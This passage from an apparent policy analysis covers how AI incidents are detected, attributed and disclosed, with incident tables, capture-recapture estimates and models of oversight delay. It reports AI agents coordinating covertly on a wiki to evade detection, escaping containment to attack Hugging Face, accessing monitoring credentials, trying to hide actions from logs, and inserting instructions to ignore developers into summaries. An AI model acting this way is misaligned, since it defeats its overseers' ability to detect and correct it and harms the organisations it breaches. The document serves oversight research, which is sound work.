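Even the 5% figure is too high. The 48 incidents had 163 reports tagged as responses, but only five met AIID's definition, which requires a public, official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. The others mostly recorded what victims and lawmakers had said, or a spokesperson's answer to a reporter. Richards and colleagues found no sign that any company had submitted a response itself. But the editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so they may have missed some older ones.

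*Whose Risks Count?* looked for company disclosures in another source, the filings listed companies make to the SEC. Companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents there, or 1.7%. Those filings are meant for investors, so a fault that a company explained only on its blog would not count. Neither source reveals much about what companies find in their own systems.

### Three entries for one wiki

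The OECD monitor has at least three entries for the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. An AI system wrote all three summaries. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page shows one entry, with the correct date of 24 May 2026.

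The Hugging Face attack has at least five more entries of its own. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July, and the latest of the five, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 6 August. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so articles published further apart may become separate events. A story with new revelations every week will therefore look like several incidents.

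Human editors avoid most duplicates but still have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could have treated the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. It also has no clear start, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use. If a database gives the whole scandal one entry and a single car crash another, we can't use its counts to compare how many people each kind of failure harms.

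Counts over time can mislead even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures, assuming that other chatbots behaved similarly. The estimate rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while entries rose nearly tenfold and the number of people at risk grew.

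### Which incidents get into a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and create a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

Differences at each stage multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of chatbots giving shocking answers and 1,000 cases of credit-scoring models treating people unfairly. If 90% of the chatbot cases pass each of the six stages, 531 enter the database, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. If 50% of the credit cases pass each stage, only 16 do. The database then contains about 33 times as many chatbot cases, although the two problems were equally common.

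The same process favours some discoverers over others. A user who posts a chatbot's shocking answer makes it easy for reporters to find, while an engineer who finds the same answer during testing may tell only her manager. That probably helps explain why internal monitoring accounted for only 5% of the AIID cases that Mumtaz and colleagues studied.

The databases also have no standard field for who discovered an incident. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields in AIID and AIAAIC and found only six in common, such as the date, the developer and the deployer. AIAAIC has a field called "media triggers", but the event that brings a problem into the news may come long after someone first noticed it. AIID credits the person who first submitted a report of the incident, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), but that person may only have read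 about it in *The Guardian*. One of the OECD's entries on the German wiki names the researchers who found the agents' posts, but only in the summary text, where such information is hard to count.

Researchers who want this information have to extract it from the articles. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, classified 202 AIAAIC incidents by several features, including the source of disclosure. But the articles often don't mention who first noticed the incident.

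### Twenty-four cases

The table below separates first notice, attribution and disclosure in 24 cases. The first twelve come from the databases: the six incidents that Richards and colleagues quote as typical, their one detailed case study, the three they describe as having official responses, and the two that open *Whose Risks Count?*. The other twelve appeared in earlier sections. For each of the six detection channels, they include two cases detected at least partly through that channel. None comes from a company's threat report.

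If the responsible system was obvious at once, the channel credited with noticing the problem is also credited with attributing it. Only disclosure to the public counts as disclosure, so journalists are credited with it if nobody is known to have spoken publicly before the first news article. "Officials" are regulators, auditors and the police. A question mark marks doubtful coding.

| Case | Kind | First notice | Attribution | Disclosure |
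|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok shows new users false claims about the war in Ukraine | Failure | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire engine in Indiana, killing a woman | Failure | Affected people | Officials? | Journalists? |
| AI-generated sitcom *Nothing, Forever* broadcasts transphobic dialogue | Failure | Affected people? | Affected people? | Affected people? |
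| Chicago prosecutors use ShotSpotter evidence against an innocent man | Failure | Affected people? | Affected people? | Journalists? |
| Fake nude images of girls circulate in Almendralejo, Spain | Misuse | Affected people? | Officials? | Journalists? |
| Scammers posing as Brad Pitt take $850,000 from a French woman | Misuse | Affected people? | Nobody? | Journalists? |
| Fake nude images of pupils circulate at a New Jersey high school | Misuse | Affected people | Nobody? | Affected people? |
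| Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist messages | Failure? | Affected people | Affected people | Affected people |
| Security robot hits a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre | Failure | Affected people | Affected people | Journalists? |
| Google's Gemini produces images of racially diverse Nazis | Failure | Affected people | Affected people | Affected people |
| Gemini tells a student to die | Failure | Affected people | Affected people | Journalists? |
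| Google search changes cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80% | Failure? | Affected people? | Affected people? | Journalists? |
| Tumbler Ridge killer's ChatGPT account | Misuse? | Company | Company | Journalists? |
| Three Claude break-ins | Failure | Company | Company | Company |
| Hugging Face break-in | Failure | Affected people | Company? | Affected people |
| Grok's altered photographs | Misuse | Affected people | Affected people | Affected people |
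| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Failure | Researchers? | Researchers | Researchers |
| Agents' posts on DseWiki | Failure | Affected people | Researchers | Researchers? |
| Meta's chatbot rules on children | Failure? | Journalists? | Employees | Journalists |
| Requests to Grok for abuse images | Misuse | Employees | Employees | Journalists |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | Failure | Journalists | Journalists | Journalists |
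| Sweden's benefit-fraud model | Failure | Journalists? | Journalists | Journalists |
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | Failure | Affected people? | Affected people? | Officials |
| Rotterdam's benefit-fraud model | Failure | Officials? | Officials? | Officials? |

Of the 72 codings for the three steps, 32 are doubtful. For example, the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned the show *Nothing, Forever*, but the short description of the case doesn't include whether viewers or Twitch's staff noticed the dialogue first. The attribution in the Hugging Face case could equally go to Hugging Face itself, since the two companies identified the source together. Tay is hard to classify as misuse or failure because some users deliberately provoked it.

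### How the ranking changes

The next table adds up the codings, with the number of doubtful ones in brackets.

| Channel | First notice | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | 15 (6) | 9 (4) | 6 (2) |
| Journalists | 3 (2) | 2 (0) | 12 (8) |
| Researchers | 2 (1) | 3 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Company | 2 (0) | 3 (1) | 1 (0) |
| Employees | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 0 |
| Officials | 1 (1) | 3 (3) | 2 (1) |
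| Nobody | 0 | 2 (2) | 0 |

The people affected noticed most of the problems, but journalists disclosed more of them than any other group did. Employees disclosed none themselves, although in two cases journalists published information that employees had given them. A count of disclosures alone would leave out that contribution.

The journalists' lead in disclosures is uncertain because eight of their twelve depend on the rule that credits them when nobody else is known to have spoken first. Without the doubtful codings, journalists and affected people tie at four each. Affected people's lead in first notice is firmer, since they still account for nine of the 14 certain codings.

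Where the cases came from matters more. Affected people were first to notice 11 of the 12 database cases but only 4 of the other 12. The database cases tend to involve harm that somebody could see on a screen or in the street. The other 12 had to include every channel, so their results are more evenly spread. A sample with more cases from either group would give a different ranking, so the table can't show how often people discover problems through each channel in general.

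#### Misuse and failure

Affected people were the first to notice most cases of both misuse (4 of 6) and failure (11 of 18). Researchers, journalists and officials were the first to notice six failures but no misuse. This makes sense, because outsiders can test a product but rarely see what other customers ask of it. But six cases of misuse are too few to establish the pattern, and company threat reports include at least one operation that outside researchers found first.

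There is better evidence that misuse is harder to attribute. *Whose Risks Count?* combined the three databases into 9,001 incidents, including 3,828 cases of deliberate misuse. In 1,706 of these (45%), the sources named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. Some of the culprits may still have been known, because the study didn't count people who used AI privately as deployers. But if a woman receives a fake nude picture of herself, she may have no way to learn which app made it, so the developer never appears in the record.

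#### Adding the companies' own cases

Company threat reports change the ranking of misuse completely. The three OpenAI and Anthropic reports counted earlier describe 46 misuse cases, and the companies explained how 15 of them began.

| First notice of misuse | Table cases only | With the 15 explained cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 13 |
| Affected people | 4 | 4 |
| Other AI or technology companies | 0 | 2 |
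| Researchers | 0 | 1 |
| Employees | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 21 |

The company's share rises from 17% to 62%. If we add the 31 unexplained cases as well, the share could be as low as 25%, if all of them began with outside tips, or as high as 85%, if all began with the company's own work. The disclosure count also changes if the companies get credit for making all 46 cases public, and they then lead journalists by 47 to 12 across the combined 70 cases.

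Neither version is more correct. News reports tend to cover victims who can speak for themselves, whereas threat reports cover operations that a company could see and chose to disclose. A scam may well appear in only one of them, even if the same ring wrote the prompts and caused the losses.

### Estimating the cases on no list

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If few do, there must be many fish they haven't caught. Statisticians apply the same idea, called capture-recapture, to lists of people or events.

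Suppose one list contains *n*₁ incidents, another contains *n*₂, and *m* incidents appear on both. Then:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

For example, suppose the first list contains 200 incidents and the second contains 150, with 60 on both. The first list then includes 60 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 divided by 0.4, or 500. The two lists contain 290 different incidents, so an estimated 210 are on neither.

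This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Incident databases don't meet this condition because they rely on many of the same newspapers. Suppose that 2,000 incidents happened but newspapers covered only 500. If one database picks 200 of those 500 and the other picks 150, they would share 60 by chance, so the formula again gives 500. That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 1,500.

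If both databases are more likely to include the most striking stories, they overlap more and the estimate falls further. An overlap of 100 instead of 60 would reduce it to 300. Some entries also appear in both databases because AIAAIC was one of AIID's seven largest submitters.

Failed matches cause the opposite error. If a researcher overlooks 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists give different names or dates, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. The OECD entries that place the German wiki in 2023 and 2024 could easily cause this mistake, and duplicates would raise the estimate further by making the list look longer than it is.

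Company threat reports would be a useful second list because they don't depend on newspapers, but they are especially hard to match to news cases. They often omit victims' names and describe accounts that no victim saw. If a researcher compared 46 cases from these reports with 200 from the news and recognised only one match, the formula would give a total of 9,200 cases, which would mostly reflect how difficult the matching was.

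Statisticians can correct for lists that depend on each other. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) included this dependence in its model for survivors of the September 11 attacks and the Gulf War, and estimated that more people were missing from the records than earlier studies had found. Dividing cases into groups can help too. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems and allows separate estimates by period or region. An AI study could estimate car crashes and romance scams separately, because crashes are much harder to hide.

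*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI agents whose logs are incomplete. All its data are synthetic, so researchers can check an estimate against the true number of missing actions, which they can't do for real incidents. Dyck and colleagues used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate undetected fraud, but the AI industry has had no comparable event.

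No correction can recover a kind of incident that none of the lists could have recorded. For AI scams, a sample of fraud complaints to banks or the police would therefore help more than another database of newspaper articles. The complaints would need to include the account names, phone numbers or web addresses that the scammers used, so that AI companies could search their logs for them.

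## Where additional oversight effort would do most

News databases and company reports rank the detection channels so differently that a funder can't rely on either to decide where to spend additional money. A simple model of how long a problem lasts before somebody acts on it is more useful, although we have to guess its inputs.

### How long until somebody acts

Suppose that channel *i* finds a given problem at a rate of *r*ᵢ times per day, and that somebody acts on a share *q*ᵢ of its findings. Adding up *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ over all the channels gives the rate at which findings lead to action, so:

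expected days until action = 1 ÷ Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Suppose a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice about medicines. The company's own monitoring finds the fault once in 30 days on average, outsiders find it once in 90 days, and the company acts on everything outsiders report. If managers also act on every internal finding, the rate of action is 1/30 + 1/90 per day, and the expected wait before the company acts is 22.5 days. If they act on half of the internal findings, the wait is 36 days. If they ignore them all, it is 90 days, the same as with no internal monitoring.

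The next table shows how the wait, in days, would change with more detection.

| Internal findings that managers act on | Present detection | Twice the internal detection | Twice the outside detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.5 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Half | 36 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
| None | 90 | 90 | 45 |

A company that ignores half of its findings can cut the wait from 36 days to 22.5 either by doubling its detection or by keeping its present monitoring and acting on everything it finds. Acting on everything would probably be much cheaper, since doubling detection takes more software, computing and staff. Doubling detection would also double the number of warnings that managers ignore.

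More generally, if the wait is *T* days, a small increase in *r*ᵢ shortens it by about *T*²*q*ᵢ times the increase, and a small increase in *q*ᵢ shortens it by about *T*²*r*ᵢ times the increase. Extra detection therefore shortens the wait most in channels whose findings are most likely to lead to action, and better escalation shortens it most in channels that already find the most.

Outsiders save more time when a company acts on fewer of its own staff's findings. If the company acts on all of them, the wait for action would be 30 days without outsiders, and outsiders shorten it by 7.5 days. If it acts on half, they shorten the wait by 24 days. If it acts on none, nobody would ever act without outsiders.

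### When channels miss the same things

The formula assumes that every finding has the same chance of leading to action, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. Managers are probably more consistent. Suppose they always ignore one kind of problem that makes up half the total. Those problems last 90 days and the others 22.5, so the average is about 56 days instead of 36. Doubling internal detection then cuts the average only to 51 days, because managers ignore the extra warnings about the neglected kind. Acting on every finding still cuts it to 22.5 days. OpenAI's responses to its three early signals in 2026 look more like consistent neglect than bad luck, which makes the case for fixing escalation stronger than it is under the formula.

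The example also assumes that the company acts on every outside report, which is optimistic. Campaigners warned xAI about its image generator months before Grok's altered photographs spread. If the company in the example ignored half of the outside reports as well as half of its own findings, the wait would be 45 days.

Detection rates also change over time, but the formula treats them as constant. A break-in can be over in a weekend, and the chance of discovering it later may drop to almost nothing once somebody deletes the logs. Publicity raises the chance of discovery, as when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

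The most important assumption is that the channels are independent, so that a problem one of them misses is no harder than usual for the others to find. Suppose instead that one problem in five is ten times harder for both the company and outsiders to find. Even if the company acts on everything, ordinary problems last 22.5 days on average and hard ones 225, for an overall average of 63. If both channels double their efforts but find only ordinary problems faster, the overall average falls to 54 days. Adding a third channel that takes an average of 90 days to find either kind of problem would cut it to 27. Adding a slow channel that looks in a different way can therefore help more than greatly increasing effort in the existing ones.

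If several teams rely on the same monitoring software, an AI agent that interferes with it could hide an attack from all of them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets when they attacked the company's internal systems on 19 July. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now wants several independent controls for each security goal.

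Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. Companies that depend on this method could stop detecting the same behaviour at about the same time.

### The weakest step for each hazard

Putting more effort into a step that already works well does little if the next step fails. For each of five hazards, the table lists the channels best placed to find it, the step most likely to fail, and a measure that would help.

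| Hazard | Best-placed channels | Weakest step | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Company monitoring; affected people | Attribution: victims see the harm, but the company has the logs | Staff who match victims' reports with company logs |
| Escaped agents | Company monitoring; the organisations the agents enter | Escalation: warnings don't reach someone who will stop the run | Escalation rules with named decision-makers |
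| Unfair decisions | Outside researchers; journalists; auditors | First notice: each person sees only one result | Researcher access to decisions and outcomes |
| Hidden company misconduct | Employees | Escalation: the managers who could act may be responsible | Protected and paid tips |
| Misuse of downloadable models | Affected people; outside researchers | Attribution: the developer has no logs to search | Public funding for independent searches |

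These are the usual weak points, but individual cases differ. For example, OpenAI knew which account belonged to the future Tumbler Ridge killer, so the failure in that case of possible misuse was in escalation.

Laws may offer limited help with escaped agents. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blamed for the break-in, which OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers the company's released models but covers internal ones only in some cases. Until the law clearly covers internal models, a company's own rules for stopping a test will matter more than its duty to report one.

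Downloadable models are the hardest case, but scammers who use them still need websites, phone numbers and ways to receive money. In AP's investigation of Myanmar's scam compounds, for example, a firm traced payments. An independent team could look for services that sell altered images or scam software, then give the police or the hosting company enough information to act.

### Comparing the measures

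Nobody has tested these measures against one another, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and studies in earlier sections.

| Measure | Likely cost | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rules with named decision-makers | Low: staff time and some needless pauses | OpenAI's early signals; Tumbler Ridge | Strong on the problem, weak on the remedy |
| Log retention and retrospective review | High: storage, computing and loss of privacy | Hospital record reviews; Anthropic's search | Strong |
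| Protected and paid tips | Moderate: investigators and rewards | Healthcare fraud cases | Moderate for rewards, weak for protection alone |
| Researcher access | Low to moderate: vetting and secure computers | Studies of facial recognition and sepsis software | Strong that it finds faults, weak on how often |
| Public funding for independent searches | Low: a few salaries for each team | The German wiki; Volkswagen's diesels | Moderate: known successes only |
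| Staff to process reports | Moderate, and higher if reports increase | X's handling of complaints; the SEC's tips | Weak to moderate |
| Duties to notify victims | Low | OpenAI and Hugging Face comparing records | Weak: one clear case |

#### Escalation rules

A written plan for handling warnings isn't enough. OpenAI already has a governance framework under which staff judge the severity of warnings from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and inform the right teams. But after the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it would specify which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, isolate a system or tell outsiders that OpenAI's agents have affected them. It is also working on software to end a test if the people on call don't answer an alert quickly.

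The main drawback is the time lost to unnecessary pauses. Suppose that one serious alert in 50 comes before a break-in that would cost $5 million, and that pausing a test for a day costs $50,000 and prevents the break-in. Pausing after every alert prevents an average of $100,000 in losses per alert, twice what it costs, even though 49 of the 50 pauses are unnecessary. A responder who will have to explain the lost day to a colleague may still be tempted to let the test run. The rule should therefore make pausing the default and name the person who has to justify continuing.

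#### Keeping and reviewing logs

Old records can contain signs that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board around 26 May, but the company's later investigation found that an agent had first written a file to the shared server on 20 April, about five weeks earlier. A single file might have seemed harmless then, but it later helped OpenAI date the start of the behaviour.

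Companies need to keep records long enough for this kind of search. Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth Claude break-in about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its test records after 90 days would have lost the evidence. A year would be a sensible minimum for records of tests and training runs, which contain few private conversations. Customer conversations need a shorter retention limit or stricter controls on who can read them.

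Reviewers can also find more problems by starting with the conversations most likely to contain them. OpenAI had AI models search stored ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and found that conversations with these signs were roughly twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour. If 1% of ordinary conversations contain a problem, a reviewer would have to read about 100 ordinary conversations to find one, but only about 50 flagged conversations. This method would miss users who enjoy being misled, as many users whom ChatGPT flattered in 2025 probably did, so reviewers should also read a random sample. OpenAI searched only the conversations of users who had let it use their data to improve its models, which protects privacy but leaves out everyone who refused.

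OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That would be $20 million on a training run that costs $100 million in computing. Reviewing a sample of old records costs far less than checking everything as it happens, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

#### Tips from insiders

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, similar to or higher than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the SEC's rates would pay at most $100,000 to $300,000. That is unlikely to persuade a senior engineer to risk a career and shares that may be worth far more. California would need larger fines or a separate reward fund. Beri and Baker add that a reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a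 company could arrange a violation together and share the profit.

The paper's 30 cases can't show how well rewards work, since only four of the whistleblowers used an official process that could have paid them. The paper does cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The healthcare frauds also suggest that rewards encourage reporting, so rewards have stronger evidence behind them than job protection alone.

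#### Searches and access for outsiders

Four researchers found the German wiki using little more than an AI model's suggestions and public web pages. They then reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the agents' thousands of posts stood out once someone looked. Agents on a busier website would be harder to spot, and a site that permanently erases deleted pages would leave much less evidence.

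A team of four paid $200,000 each would cost $800,000 a year plus computing, which is little compared with the monitoring budget of a leading AI company. But we seldom hear about searches that found nothing, so nobody knows how many teams would have to look for each discovery. Funders could require every team to publish what it searched and how long it took, even when it found nothing.

Researchers who study unfair decisions need data on those decisions and their outcomes. A hospital or a city can provide it without the developer's help. For example, researchers used the University of Michigan's records to test Epic's sepsis model. Public bodies that buy AI systems could insist on the right to share this data with approved researchers. Securing that right would take little effort at the time of purchase but would be hard later.

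#### Processing reports and telling victims

The SEC's office has only 30 to 50 employees to sort nearly 25,000 tips a year, according to figures Beri and Baker cite. Each employee must sort two or three tips every working day, which leaves little time to investigate any of them.

AI companies could start by treating safety reports as carefully as security reports. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* sets a target of acknowledging reports of technical security flaws within three business days. It excludes reports of invented answers and of ways around a model's safeguards, which it directs to other channels. OpenAI could set the same target for those channels with little extra work, although a quick acknowledgement only helps if someone then investigates the report.

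Victims also need to know whose system harmed them. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported its break-in to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so the police had no company to question. Requiring AI companies to notify victims would alert victims to change their passwords. It could also give investigators evidence that the AI company doesn't have, as happened when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records.

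In September, OpenAI began a voluntary programme for disclosing misaligned behaviour (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A longer investigation before publication is reasonable, but those third parties often need to hear first. The law could set a separate deadline of a few days for telling them privately. Anthropic did this in July, contacting victims within about three days of finding its first three break-ins.

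### Inside the company or outside

The main dispute is whether to strengthen companies' own monitoring or monitoring by outsiders. Supporters of internal monitoring can point out that much of the evidence never leaves the company. In one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore its developers' messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI identified 27 such summaries, none of which an outsider could have found on the web. Internal software also works faster and at a larger scale than any volunteer can.

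Supporters of outside channels can reply that a company may find a problem and keep quiet. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that OpenAI was publishing general warnings about its models while withholding a specific incident it already knew about. It also states that automated detection had not found any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's agent breakouts. That second claim is too strong, because OpenAI's security software raised alerts about its agents on 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring only after the posts on the wiki had stopped, so the wiki is a poor test of the new system. But better software would not have prevented the silence, because it began after officials already knew about the incident.

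#### False alarms

Company monitoring produces far more alerts than outsiders do, and nearly all of them may be false. Researchers usually check findings before reporting them, so their reports are more reliable but slower. Tips and complaints fall between the two. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment, because a company that expects fines whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. That is true for penalties, but false tips still take up investigators' time.

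Some internal methods avoid much of this problem. OpenAI is adding decoy tripwires, such as a fake password that no legitimate program needs to access. An alert from a decoy is much more likely to be real than one from a classifier that scans millions of conversations. Tripwires work best for detecting intruders and escaped agents, and would not reveal an unfair hiring tool.

#### Secrecy

Internal monitoring is better at keeping private conversations, security flaws and trade secrets confidential, but it also hides embarrassing facts that the public should know. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't solve this alone, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. They suggest letting some auditors read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality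 agreement, or using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

AI summaries would need checking, because METR and Redwood's agents made errors when analysing the Hugging Face attack. Reading records on site is slower but more reliable. Audits that aim for greater certainty cost more, so a regulator could begin with a limited annual review and order a deeper one after a serious incident.

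#### Crowding out internal reports

Rewards give employees a reason to bypass their managers, and may also lead them to see reporting as a financial opportunity rather than a moral duty. Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have some moral motive, but experimental evidence is mixed on whether money weakens such motives. Beri and Baker judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh this risk, which seems reasonable for concealed misconduct but less certain for ordinary faults.

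A weakness of internal reporting is that it depends on someone being willing to disagree with a decision that looks sensible. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* asks employees to raise safety concerns that colleagues are not addressing, but also to consider whether managers decided in good faith and after real debate, in which case "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice for most arguments at work. But the responders who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June may also have had good intentions and reasons that seemed sound, and a colleague following this advice might have said nothing.

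Under the September programme, employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. This helps when a middle manager is cautious, but does little if senior leaders made the decision. A law that asks employees to report ordinary faults internally first should therefore set a deadline for the company to respond. It could protect and reward employees who go to a regulator if the company hasn't responded properly within 12 business days, the longer of OpenAI's two fixed targets.

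#### Adaptation by wrongdoers

People who want to avoid detection learn from every detection method that becomes known. AI agents may also try to hide their actions, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Preventing agents from altering those logs is therefore as important as improving the software that reads them.

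Outside searches that look for repeated phrases are just as easy to evade. Companies can also adapt, since managers who fear leaks may write less down or tell fewer colleagues, and a company that sees researchers embarrass a more open rival may publish less data. These reactions are a good reason to support several channels that use different evidence, because a wrongdoer who hides from one may still be detected through another.

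### Who should pay for what

Neither side of the dispute has the stronger case on all four points, but the two approaches can be funded from different sources. AI companies earn the revenue from their models and create the risks, so the law can require them to pay for escalation rules, log retention and regular reviews. If a charity gave a large AI company $1 million for monitoring, the company might spend $1 million less of its own money.

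Public and charitable money would do more where no company has a reason to pay, such as for independent searches, researchers' access to data, and staff to process victims' reports. Each of these also adds a way to find problems that differs from the company's own. In the example of shared blind spots, adding a different method helped more than doubling existing efforts. A public tip office would cost more and need new laws, but employees are often the only people who can reveal misconduct by senior managers.

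A legislator who could make only two changes should probably start with escalation rules and a duty to keep logs. The rules cost little, and logs are expensive to store but can't be recreated later if nobody kept them. Both measures depend on the company's honesty and would do little about a company determined to hide a problem, so protection for employees should come next.

How a company should divide its effort between detection and escalation depends on how often its managers act on what their staff find, which outsiders don't currently know. An auditor could estimate this by choosing 20 serious alerts at random and checking whether each one reached someone with the power to act, and what that person did. If managers had responded properly to 10 of the 20, the share for all serious alerts would probably be between about 27% and 73%. Even with a range that wide, the auditor could conclude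 that the company should fix its escalation before buying more detection software.
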